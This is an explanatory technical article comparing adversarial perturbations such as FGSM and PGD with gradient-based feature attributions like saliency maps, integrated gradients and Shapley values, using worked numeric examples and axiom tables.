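# Can adversarial perturbation directions serve as feature attributions?

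## What a feature attribution and an adversarial perturbation are

A feature attribution is a list of scores for how much each feature of an input mattered to a machine-learning model's prediction. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to alter the model's output. People use attributions to explain or debug models and perturbations to study model security. Computing either one often starts with the gradient of the model's output with respect to its input, so an adversarial perturbation might also serve as an attribution.

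GoogLeNet, a neural network that recognises objects in photographs, has been used to study both adversarial perturbations and feature attributions. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used it to demonstrate an attack. For every pixel value in a photograph, they worked out whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's error, then moved every value by the same tiny amount in the direction that increased the error. A person can't see the change, but it switched the network's label from "panda" to "gibbon" in the example that *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used the gradients of a network with the same architecture, trained on the same collection of photographs (ImageNet), to explain its predictions.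 They differentiated the winning class's score with respect to the pixels and combined the result with the photograph to make a saliency map, a picture of the pixels that had mattered.

### Score, loss and input gradient

The classifier's input is a list of d numbers, called features, written x = (x₁, …, x_d). A 224 by 224 colour picture has d = 150,528 features, one for each pixel and colour channel. The classifier computes a score f_c(x) for every class c and picks the class with the highest score. Some papers use "score" for the probability of the class and others for the logit, the raw number that the network's last step (the softmax) turns into a probability. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses the logit rather than the probability to generate images typical of a class, because a class's probability can also rise when the scores of the other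 classes fall.

The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how wrong a model with parameters θ is on input x when the correct label is y. For classifiers, it is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to y.

The input gradient, g, is the vector of partial derivatives of the score or the loss with respect to each feature. Its entry gᵢ is the rate at which the output changes as xᵢ changes and the other features stay fixed. One backward pass through the network (backpropagation) computes all d entries, which is a large part of why both attackers and explainers like the gradient.

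Strictly, explainers differentiate the score and attackers the loss. Liu, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, showed how close the two are. If p_y is the probability of the correct class and L is the cross-entropy, then

∇L = −(1/p_y) · ∇p_y

where ∇ means "gradient with respect to x". The vectors lie on one line and point opposite ways, so the direction that explains the probability is, reversed, the direction that attacks it. With logits the match is looser. The gradient of the loss is then −∇f_y plus an average of the gradients of all the class scores, weighted by their probabilities, and the rival classes can flip the sign of individual entries.

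### From the gradient to an attack

An attacker needs a limit on the size of the change δ, since an unlimited change could simply replace the panda with a gibbon. The limit is the perturbation budget ε, and it means nothing until somebody says how to measure size. Three measures, or norms, are common:

- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single feature, max |δᵢ|.
- ℓ2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of Σ δᵢ².
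- ℓ1 is the total amount of change, Σ |δᵢ|.

The ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms give very different sizes for the same perturbation. If each of the 150,528 values in the picture changes by 0.007, the ℓ∞ size is 0.007, the ℓ2 size is about 2.7 and the ℓ1 size is about 1,054.

The attack on GoogLeNet used an ℓ∞ budget of exactly 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. Goodfellow and colleagues named it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), and its perturbation, the gradient-sign step, is

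δ = ε · sign(∇L(θ, x, y))

Here sign replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0, so every feature with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly ε. The ℓ∞ budget allows this because it limits each feature's change separately. In practice a few features move less, because the result is usually clipped to the valid range. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes this clipping, which prevents a pixel that is already pure white from getting brighter. The formula above pushes the model away from the correct label. To push it towards a chosen label instead, the attacker subtracts the sign of the gradient of that label's loss.

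Some attacks use more of the gradient than its sign. The Fast Gradient Value method uses the gradient unchanged, and the "Fast Gradient L2" method, which *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) covers, divides it by its ℓ2 norm. Both keep the relative sizes of the entries, so some pixels change much more than others.

A single step relies on the gradient at the starting point, and the gradient of a deep network changes as the input moves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, step k is

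x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + α · sign(∇L(θ, x⁽ᵏ⁾, y)) )

where x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the input after k steps, α is the step size, and Π (the projection) moves any point that has strayed outside the budget back to the nearest point inside it. One step from x with α = ε is FGSM again.

Unlike FGSM, PGD can return many different perturbations for one image. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from up to 100,000 random points around single images of handwritten digits and small photographs. The final losses clustered tightly, but the perturbed images were about as far apart as random points in the allowed region, with angles between them close to 90°. The researchers also found perturbations that pointed partly against the gradient at the original image. So one image can have many perturbations that point in very different directions but raise the loss by about the same amount, and anyone using a perturbation as an attribution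 has to pick one or combine them.

### From the gradient to an attribution

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, define an attribution method as a function that takes a model and an input and returns d importance scores. They point out that there are d unknown scores and only one prediction to account for, so infinitely many score vectors fit. Each method below chooses among these vectors differently.

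The plain gradient map is the simplest. Simonyan and colleagues reasoned from a linear model, f(x) = w·x + b, in which the size of a weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image its score is approximately linear, with the input gradient in place of the weights. Their saliency map is

Mᵢ = |gᵢ|

with the largest value across the three colour channels standing for each pixel. Such maps hold some real information about where things are: with a standard segmentation algorithm on top, they located objects in a 2013 ImageNet competition with a 46.4% error rate, against 29.9% for the winner, though Simonyan's network had never seen a box drawn around an object. They are also grainy. *SmoothGrad* (2017) shows one for a gazelle whose bright pixels match the regions a person would pick out only roughly.

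Each entry gᵢ of the gradient is its sign times its magnitude. The saliency map keeps only the magnitude, and the gradient-sign step (FGSM) keeps only the sign. The two images can therefore be unrelated except that the same entries are zero in both, even when both come from one backward pass.

Gradient times input multiplies each entry by the feature's own value:

Aᵢ = xᵢ · gᵢ

In a linear model without a constant term, these products add up exactly to the output. The multiplication also makes the pictures sharper. *Robust Explainability* (2021) describes the input as a filter that does not depend on the model, so part of the sharpness may come straight from the photograph. A black pixel, whose value is 0, gets a score of 0 however strongly the model responds to it.

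Sundararajan and colleagues objected to both methods because the gradient can vanish where the feature plainly matters. Their example has one feature: f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the feature gets no credit, although the output would be 0 without it. Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the input with a baseline x′, a reference input such as an all-black image:

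IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

As t goes from 0 to 1, the point moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average gradient along that line, and the factor in front is the feature's change from baseline to input. In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half, so the average is ½. Multiplying by 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. The scores always sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations usually approximate the integral to within 5%.

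Sundararajan and colleagues warned against choosing a baseline only because it has a low score for the class in question. An adversarially perturbed picture of something else could also have a low score, and using it as the baseline would introduce artefacts of the perturbation into the attribution.

### Three different questions

Much of the confusion about perturbations and attributions comes from conflating three questions about a prediction. Which features is the output sensitive to at this input? Which features produced this output, compared with a baseline? What is the smallest change to the input that would alter the output?

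Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give an example in which sensitivity and contribution come apart. A model predicts capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, and an investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. Suppose the investor also wants the smallest change that adds $1,105 to the final sum. The smallest change depends on the norm:

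| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (gain per extra dollar) | 1.05 | 10 |
| Contribution to C, from a zero baseline | 105,000 | 10,000 |
| Cheapest change, ℓ∞ | 100 | 100 |
| Cheapest change, ℓ2 | 11.5 | 109.3 |
| Cheapest change, ℓ1 | 0 | 110.5 |

The rows differ, but all of them are correct. The second investment is nearly ten times as sensitive as the first, while the first contributed over ten times as much. Depending on how size is measured, the smallest change alters both investments equally, alters the first very little, or alters only the second.

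The difference is easier to overlook with images, because both kinds of result are shown as heatmaps. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek, Wiegand and Müller, 2017) discusses a photograph of a rooster partly hidden behind yellow flowers. A sensitivity map can highlight the flowers, since changing those pixels could uncover more of the bird and raise the "rooster" score. But the network answered "rooster" because of the red comb and wattle, so a method that divides up the score itself should highlight those instead.

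Liu and colleagues describe two ways that attacks search for a small, damaging change to the input. An attacker can fix the outcome (a different label) and look for the smallest change that achieves it, or limit the size of the change and look for the most damaging one within that limit. FGSM and PGD take the second approach. The first is close to what Wang and colleagues call counterfactual explanation, the search for a minimal and meaningful change that would have altered the prediction, which they treat as a separate kind of explanation from attribution. Sensitivity is still related to the search for the smallest change, since Simonyan and colleagues read their map as marking the pixels that "need to be changed the least to affect the class score the most".

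### Fair and faithful

Whether a perturbation makes a good attribution depends on the standard. An attribution is fair if it divides credit according to stated axioms, such as that equal contributions get equal credit and that the shares sum to the total. It is faithful if a stated test shows that it correctly identifies what the model's output depends on. One such test is to replace the top-ranked parts of an image with random values and measure how fast the score falls.

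A direction can identify the features a model uses but divide credit among them badly, or the reverse. The gradient-sign step in the investment example moves both investments by $100. It includes exactly the features the model uses, so it would pass a test that checked only for those. But it divides credit poorly, since $1,000 of the added $1,105 comes from the second investment and $105 from the first. The opposite happens with f = min(x₁, x₂), a function that Sundararajan and colleagues discuss, at the point (1, 3) with a baseline of zero. The gradient direction contains only x₁, and integrated gradients, which satisfies completeness and several other axioms, also gives x₁ all the credit. Yet setting either feature to zero makes the output zero, so a test that deletes one feature at a time would record x₂ as a miss.

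The axioms are open to dispute. The Shapley value, which averages over all orders of adding the features, splits the credit equally for this same function. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two results "somewhat subjective". They also argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its type to meet their requirements. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that others have found counterexamples to these uniqueness claims, and prove new versions under different sets of axioms. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method". They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A perturbation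 that disagrees with one established attribution may therefore well agree with another.

Researchers differ on how to regard adversarial perturbations. Liu and colleagues treat much of the work on attacks as an extension of model interpretation, and they see the attack direction and the explanation as two interpretations of the same vector. Ancona and colleagues distinguish sensitivities, which show how to change an input, including by adversarial perturbation, from contributions relative to a baseline, which are what people usually want from an explanation. Goodfellow and colleagues saw adversarial examples as a symptom of models that behave too linearly. They trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. This model is simple enough that the gradient-sign step gives the exact worst-case perturbation, which consists of the signs of the model's weights. It raised the error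 rate from 1.6% to 99%. They noted that the pattern had no connection a human observer could readily recognise with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

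## Why a gradient-sign step changes every feature by the same amount

The gradient-sign step, ε·sign(g), changes a pixel that hardly affects the prediction by exactly as much as one that dominates it. When the attacker measures a perturbation's size with the ℓ∞ norm, changing every pixel equally is the best strategy within the size limit, whatever the model has learned. With ℓ2 or ℓ1, the same gradient leads to very unequal changes.

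### The attacker's problem

If g is the gradient of the loss at x, a small change δ raises the loss by roughly

g·δ = g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d

This first-order approximation treats the model as linear around x. The attacker wants the δ that makes the sum as large as possible within the budget.

An ℓ∞ budget requires only that no feature changes by more than ε. Each feature therefore has its own allowance, and spending one feature's allowance takes nothing from the others, so the attacker can deal with the features one at a time. The term gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and is as big as the allowance permits, which makes the term ε|gᵢ|. A feature with a tiny gradient still gets the full ε, because its allowance can't go anywhere else. Doing this for every feature gives

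δ = ε · sign(g)

and the loss rises by about ε(|g₁| + … + |g_d|), which is ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient.

Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, derive the step this way and point out that an ℓ∞ budget changes every entry of the input by the same amount. Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, describe the same problem geometrically. The perturbations within an ℓ∞ budget fill a box, and a linear function on a box reaches its maximum at a corner, where every feature has moved by the full +ε or −ε.

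A model with four features is enough to see all of this. Let the score be f = w·x, with

w = (2, 0.5, −0.01, 0) and x = (0.2, 3, 4, 5)

so that f = 1.86. The gradient of f is w at every input, which makes the first-order calculation exact. With ε = 0.1, an attacker who wants to lower the score moves each feature against the sign of its weight:

δ = (−0.1, −0.1, +0.1, 0)

The score falls by 0.251. If the weights were instead (0.001, 7, −300, 0), the third feature, which was almost irrelevant, would matter far more than the others. The perturbation would still be the same four numbers, so it can't be used to tell the two models apart.

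The fourth feature has a weight of zero, so any change to it between −0.1 and 0.1 would serve the attacker equally well. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (Lyu, Huang and Liang, 2015) defines sign(0) as 0, which leaves the feature unchanged. This is only a convention under ℓ∞, but with an ℓ2 or ℓ1 budget the attacker would have to leave the feature unchanged, since changing it would use up budget that has more effect on other features.

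The original reason for giving each feature its own allowance was that measurements have limited precision. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that an 8-bit image discards differences in brightness smaller than 1/255 of the range, and argued that a sensible classifier should therefore give the same answer if every pixel changes by less than that. This reason for limiting each pixel separately depends on the precision of the camera or file format, not on which pixels a particular network relies on.

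"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" uses a linear model to show why such small changes do so much damage. If a gradient-sign step changes each of n features by ε, and the weights have average magnitude m, the score changes by εmn. The effect on the score therefore grows with n, while the change to each feature stays at ε. In a picture with 150,528 values and an average weight magnitude of 0.01, changing each value by 0.007 moves the score by about 10.5, an average of 0.00007 per value.

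### How far the first-order argument reaches

Deep networks are not linear, so the sign step is only approximately the best attack on them. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves that the loss after a sign step differs from the highest loss within an ℓ∞ budget of ε by a term of order ε². When the budget is small enough for this to hold, halving it cuts the bound on the difference to about a quarter. The proof also covers the normalised gradient under ℓ2.

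A real attack need not be small in this sense. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions within which the network is exactly linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the line from an image to its FGSM version seems to cross many of these regions, and that FGSM directions tend to cross more than random directions do. The paper argues that this contradicts Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation of adversarial examples. But the number of crossings alone is not enough to refute that explanation, since the slope could change only slightly at each one.

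The formula returns ±ε for every nonzero entry of the gradient, so those features change by the same amount even where the approximation is inaccurate and the step is a poor attack.

### The same gradient under other norms

Lyu and colleagues solved the attacker's problem for a whole family of norms. The ℓp norm of δ is (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), which gives ℓ1 at p = 1, ℓ2 at p = 2, and ℓ∞ as p grows without limit. For p above 1 the best first-order perturbation is

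δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ) · ( |gᵢ| / ‖g‖_q )^(1/(p−1)), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The exponent 1/(p−1) controls how strongly the size of each feature's change depends on the size of its gradient entry. At p = 2 the exponent is 1, so the changes are proportional to the gradient. As p grows, the exponent shrinks towards 0, and any positive number raised to the power 0 is 1, so only ε·sign(gᵢ) remains. As p falls towards 1, the exponent grows without limit, and the perturbation concentrates on the feature with the largest gradient entry in absolute value.

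In the example, the first weight is 4 times the second. With the model unchanged, the attack moves the first feature 16 times as far as the second at p = 1.5, 4 times as far at p = 2, twice as far at p = 3 and about 1.15 times as far at p = 11.

The three usual norms give these attacks on the example, each with ε = 0.1:

| Norm | Perturbation δ | Change in f |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (−0.1, −0.1, +0.1, 0) | −0.251 |
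| ℓ2 | about (−0.097, −0.024, +0.0005, 0) | −0.206 |
| ℓ1 | (−0.1, 0, 0, 0) | −0.2 |

An ℓ2 budget limits the sum of the squared changes to the features. The first small change to a feature uses almost none of the budget, and each further change of the same size uses more. The attacker therefore does best to change the weaker features a little too, until using slightly more of the budget on any feature would have the same effect. An ℓ1 budget limits the sum of the absolute changes, so a unit of change uses the same amount of the budget however far a feature has already moved. The attacker therefore changes only the feature with the largest gradient. If two features tie for the largest gradient, any split between them is equally good. *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) assumes for simplicity that there are no ties.

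The best first-order change, shown in the last column, is always ε times the dual norm of the gradient, which is the norm with the matching q. *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (2024) gives the ℓ∞ case, where the dual is the ℓ1 norm. Here the ℓ1 norm is 2 + 0.5 + 0.01 = 2.51, so with ε = 0.1 the change is 0.251.

A budget of 0.1 allows larger perturbations under ℓ∞ than under the other norms, so the table doesn't show that the ℓ∞ attack is the most efficient. The ℓ∞ perturbation has an ℓ2 length of about 0.173. Scaled down to a length of 0.1, it would lower the score by only 0.145, compared with 0.206 for the ℓ2 attack. Researchers usually set a different budget for each norm. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) used 0.03 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Even with these separate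 budgets, a full sign step of 0.03 would exceed the limits for ℓ2 and ℓ1.

Maini and colleagues also observe that the steepest direction under a given norm can differ greatly from the gradient. In the four-feature example, the angle between the gradient and its sign is about 45°.

### Equal changes, unequal effects

The sign step changes the first three features by the same amount, but the effects differ. To first order, feature i contributes gᵢδᵢ, and since δᵢ = ε·sign(gᵢ), the size of that contribution is ε|gᵢ|. Changing the first feature lowers the score by 0.2, the second by 0.05 and the third by 0.001.

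Multiplying the perturbation by the gradient therefore brings back the magnitudes that the sign erased. But they come from the gradient. The products are the plain saliency map, |gᵢ|, times the constant ε, so anyone who had the gradient already had this ranking before computing an attack. (Whether these effects make fair shares of credit is a separate matter.)

The norm still matters after the perturbation is multiplied by the gradient. Under ℓ2, the perturbation is already proportional to the gradient, so the product is proportional to the gradient squared. The first feature's effect is then 16 times the second's, compared with 4 times under ℓ∞, though both norms rank the features in the same order. Under ℓ1, every feature except the first gets zero.

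The small effects also add up. Two hundred features like the third would together lower the score as much as the first does. In an image with many thousands of pixels, most of the drop in the score can come from pixels that would each rank near the bottom.

### What the sign keeps and what it loses

The sign step preserves the direction of each feature's influence on the output. In the example, an attacker lowers the score by decreasing the first two features and increasing the third, so increasing either of the first two raises the score and increasing the third lowers it. The step also leaves features with a gradient of exactly zero unchanged. All other features change by the same amount, so the step doesn't show how they rank by influence.

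*Adaptive Perturbation for Adversarial Attack* (2021) notes that with two features, the sign function maps every gradient to one of only eight directions. If both entries are nonzero, only the four diagonals are possible. The paper argues that these inaccurate directions can make attacks less effective. That can't be right for a single small step under ℓ∞, because the sign direction is the best one to first order. The objection is stronger for several steps or a large budget.

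Attackers also have a practical reason to discard the gradient's magnitudes. Maini and colleagues note that the gradient at the original input is typically too small for ordinary gradient steps to progress efficiently. Multiplying a gradient by a positive constant doesn't change its sign, so a sign step has the same length whether the gradient is large or small.

Some evidence suggests that the discarded magnitudes help people make sense of a perturbation. Lyu and colleagues attacked a network trained on handwritten digits with the ℓ2 version and then exaggerated the perturbations tenfold. The perturbations alone still made little sense, but adding them to the digits changed the shapes. Part of a 2 disappeared so that it resembled a 7, a 3 extended towards an 8, and a 6 turned into a 5. Goodfellow and colleagues, by contrast, found the sign pattern for 3s and 7s unrecognisable. The comparison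 is loose because the two groups used different models and Lyu and colleagues picked the most striking of ten digits.

Where the gradient is close to zero, a small change can also flip its sign. If the third weight in the example changed from −0.01 to +0.01, the third entry of the perturbation would jump from +0.1 to −0.1, a change of twice the budget. In *ZeroGrad*, Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues (2021) blamed such jumps for the sudden loss of resistance to PGD that can occur in networks trained on FGSM examples. When they set the smallest 35% of gradient entries to zero, the perturbations no longer jumped sharply from one pass through the training data to the next.

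Leaving those entries out reduces the attacker's gain only slightly. If a fraction q of the d entries are no larger than a threshold t, dropping them reduces the first-order gain by at most ε·d·q·t. In the example, dropping the third feature reduces the gain from 0.251 to 0.250, even though the perturbation changes that feature as much as it changes the first.

Golgooni and colleagues doubted that every small gradient entry is fragile, so they also tried a different filter. They computed the gradient from several random starting points near the image, usually three, and kept only the features whose gradient had the same sign each time. They built this filter for training, but it would be a reasonable check before interpreting the sign of a pixel's gradient.

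### Dependence on units

A budget of 0.1 means 0.1 of whatever unit a feature comes in. Suppose the second feature is a length of 3 metres, and someone records it in centimetres instead. Its value becomes 300 and its weight becomes 0.005, so the model gives the same score as before. But a change of 0.1 now means a tenth of a centimetre, and the feature's effect in the attack falls from 0.05 to 0.0005:

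| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in every version | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 | 0 |
| Effect ε\|gᵢ\|, feature 2 in metres | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Effect ε\|gᵢ\|, feature 2 in centimetres | 0.2 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0 |

The second feature has dropped below the third, although the model's behaviour has not changed. Gradient times input does not have this problem because 3 × 0.5 and 300 × 0.005 are both 1.5.

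An attacker can avoid the problem by giving each feature its own budget εᵢ in its own units. The step becomes εᵢ·sign(gᵢ) and its effect becomes εᵢ|gᵢ|. With a budget of 10 centimetres, the second feature's effect is 0.05 again. But the ranking then depends on someone's decision about what change in a length is comparable to a given change in, say, an income.

For images the choice is easier because all pixels share a scale, though that scale varies between papers. Moon and colleagues use a budget of 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) state in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* that their ε applies to images after preprocessing and scaling.

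The choice of axes also matters. Lyu and colleagues remark that the ℓ∞ version does not treat all directions in the input space alike. If someone describes a colour by its brightness and hue instead of by amounts of red, green and blue, "equal changes to every feature" means different changes.

### Where equality breaks down

The simplest exception is clipping, which keeps each feature within its valid range. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) includes this range as a second constraint on the attacker, alongside the budget. Suppose no feature in the example can go below zero and the budget rises to 0.3. The first feature starts at 0.2, so it can fall by only 0.2, and the attack becomes (−0.2, −0.3, +0.3, 0). The first feature is the most influential, but it now changes less than the second and third.

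The same reasoning applies when clipping keeps the features within their valid range. Each feature still changes as much as it is allowed to, but the limits are no longer equal. They differ because of the image and the valid range, so the differences don't indicate importance either. This matters most for images such as handwritten digits, whose pixels Goodfellow and colleagues describe as essentially black or white. Nearly every pixel in these images is already at one end of the range and can move in only one direction.

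Software differs in its use of clipping, which the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes as optional. The report's printed formula for FGSM also leaves out the sign, so implementing it literally would produce changes proportional to the gradient.

Features with a gradient of exactly zero are another exception, but they may be rare. Doldo and colleagues inspected the gradients from some of their attacks and found that every entry was nonzero.

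Iterated attacks such as PGD can change features by different amounts. In the linear example, the gradient signs never change, so PGD ends at the same perturbation as a single step. In a deep network, a feature's gradient sign can flip from one step to the next, and its movements then partly cancel.

Doldo and colleagues attacked an undefended ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using steps of a quarter of the budget ε, and the median number of steps needed to fool it was three. An attack that starts at the original image and stops after three such steps cannot move any feature by the full ε. Ignoring clipping and zero gradients, it moves a feature by ¾ε if the gradient's sign stays the same and by ¼ε if the sign differs in one step. The size of the change therefore depends on how steady each feature's sign is, and a weak feature with a steady sign moves further than a strong one whose sign flips.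 Some attribution methods that follow an attack's path, such as MFABA, take sign steps of this kind.

If the attack keeps running, the differences in how much features change mostly disappear. Doldo and colleagues note that three standard software libraries don't check for success and always run every step. A feature whose gradient sign stays the same then reaches the limit and stays there. Moon and colleagues ran PGD to convergence on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and found most of the perturbation at the corners of the box, with similar results on ImageNet. They then built an attack that computes no gradients and considers only corners, so every pixel changes by exactly +ε or −ε. On 100 images, its local-search version reached slightly higher losses than PGD, so intermediate changes were evidently of little use to the attacker.

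Doldo and colleagues found that when PGD fails to fool a network, it often cycles through the same perturbations indefinitely, so some features never settle on a final value. In one CIFAR-10 case, it alternated between two perturbations. The cosine similarity between successive signed gradients, which is 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones, levelled off near 0.7. Since every entry was +1 or −1, about 15% of the signs flipped at each step. The other 85% of features kept the same sign, so they had to be at their limits; otherwise they would have kept moving and the perturbation could not have repeated. For the 15% that flipped, the final change depends on whether the attack stops on an odd or an even step.

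The cosine similarity between gradients can hide these sign flips because small entries barely affect it. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) uses this similarity between the gradients at successive steps to measure how steady an attack's direction is. If the third weight in the four-feature example changes from −0.01 to +0.01, the cosine similarity between the old and new gradients is above 0.9999, while the similarity between their signs is only 0.33.

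## Whether equal changes divide credit fairly

The gradient-sign step treats features equally by allowing each to change by the same amount. But a fair attribution credits each feature for what it contributed to the output, so two features get equal credit only if they contributed equally.

In the four-feature model, with weights (2, 0.5, −0.01, 0) and input (0.2, 3, 4, 5), the score is 1.86. If the baseline is an input of all zeros, where the score is 0, each feature has contributed its weight times its value:

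| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution wᵢxᵢ | 0.4 | 1.5 | −0.04 | 0 | 1.86 |
| Gradient g | 2 | 0.5 | −0.01 | 0 | 2.49 |
| sign(g) | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Feature 2 produced about 81% of the score, but feature 1 has the largest gradient, and the sign step gives the first three features equal magnitude. Rescaling the signs to add up to the score of 1.86 makes the attribution worse. The shares become 1.86, 1.86 and −1.86, so feature 3's share is as large in magnitude as the whole score, although the feature lowered the score by only 0.04.

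### The Shapley value

Contributions are easy to identify when a model only adds up a separate term for each feature. They are harder to define for a model such as f = x₁x₂. At the input (1, 1), the output is 1, and setting either feature to zero makes it 0, so each feature could be credited with the whole output.

Lloyd Shapley published a solution to this kind of problem in 1953, for players who earn a reward together. Let v(S) be the reward that a set of players S would earn without the others. The players join one at a time, and each gets credit for the amount by which the reward rises when it joins. Since this amount depends on who joined earlier, the Shapley value averages it over every possible order. For player i among d players, this gives

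φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S that leave out player i. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order.

Applying this to a model requires a definition of an absent feature. The simplest is to give absent features their baseline values, so that v(S) is the model's output with only the features in S at their real values, minus its output at the baseline. In the product example with a zero baseline, whichever feature joins first adds 0 and the other adds 1, so each gets ½. In the four-feature model, feature i adds wᵢxᵢ whatever the order, so the Shapley values are the contributions in the table.

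Sarpong and Commey list the four axioms that single out the Shapley value:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total reward. For a model, this is the same requirement as completeness.
- Symmetry: if two players add the same amount to every set of other players, they get equal shares.
- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any set gets nothing.
- Linearity: if one game is a weighted sum of two others, its shares are the same weighted sum of their shares.

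Only one rule satisfies all four axioms, and the proof is short. In a game whose value is 1 if every member of some team is present and 0 otherwise, the dummy axiom gives players outside the team nothing. Symmetry gives the members equal shares, and efficiency makes those shares add up to 1. Every other game is a weighted sum of games like this one, so linearity fixes its shares too.

### Testing the sign, the gradient and gradient times input

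Of the four axioms, linearity separates the sign step from the gradient most clearly. Differentiation is linear, so g and gradient times input both satisfy the axiom, but the sign does not. The gradients of the models 3x and −x have signs +1 and −1, which add up to 0, but the gradient of the combined model 2x has sign +1. Linearity also requires that doubling a model's output double every share, but doubling leaves the signs unchanged.

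The sign and the gradient do not satisfy efficiency, as the sums in the first table show. Gradient times input satisfies it in the four-feature model but not in the product example, where each feature scores 1, for a total of 2, while the output is 1. It also satisfies efficiency in networks built from linear layers and ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, if the layers add no constants. In such a network, doubling the input doubles the output, so the products add up to the output. Most networks do add constants, and for these FullGrad, a method that Sarpong and Commey describe, restores the total by adding the constants' contributions to the scores.

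Symmetry and the dummy axiom each have a weaker version that refers to the model rather than the game. If swapping two features never changes the output, and the features have equal values, their gradients are equal, so all three methods score them equally. (Sarpong and Commey's table of methods and axioms doesn't list this property for the gradient or gradient times input, though the argument holds for any differentiable model.) If a feature never affects the output, its gradient is zero and all three methods give it a score of zero.

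Shapley's own versions are stricter, and all three methods can fail them:

- With weights (1, 2) and input (2, 1), both features contribute 2, but their gradients are 1 and 2.
- With weights (2, −2) and input (1, −1), both features again contribute 2, but their signs are opposite.
- For f = x₁² + x₂ at (1, 1), both features contribute 1, but gradient times input gives 2 and 1.
- For f = x² − x at x = 1, the output is 0 at the input and at the baseline, so the feature contributed nothing. The gradient, its sign and gradient times input are all 1.

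The table below collects the results for a zero baseline. "Linear" means that the property always holds in linear models but can fail in others. The last row is the sensitivity axiom of integrated gradients, explained in the next part.

| Axiom | sign(g) | g | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | no | no | linear |
| Symmetry: the model treats two features alike | yes | yes | yes |
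| Symmetry: two features contribute equally | no | no | linear |
| Dummy: the model ignores the feature | yes | yes | yes |
| Dummy: the feature adds nothing | no | no | linear |
| Linearity | no | yes | yes |
| Sensitivity | linear | linear | linear |

The sign step satisfies only the two properties that concern how the model uses its features, and it satisfies both because the gradient does.

### Saturation

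Sundararajan and colleagues' sensitivity axiom requires a feature to get a nonzero score if the input and baseline differ only in that feature and produce different outputs. Their counterexample for gradients is the one-feature function from earlier, f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with an input of 2 and a baseline of 0. The function is flat at x = 2, so the gradient, its sign and gradient times input all give the feature a score of 0, although the output rises by 1 from the baseline to the input.

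This is called saturation. The gradient measures sensitivity correctly here, since no change smaller than 1 would affect the output. But the same flatness can mislead an attacker. An attacker with a budget of 1.5 could halve the output by moving x from 2 to 0.5, but the gradient-sign step leaves x unchanged.

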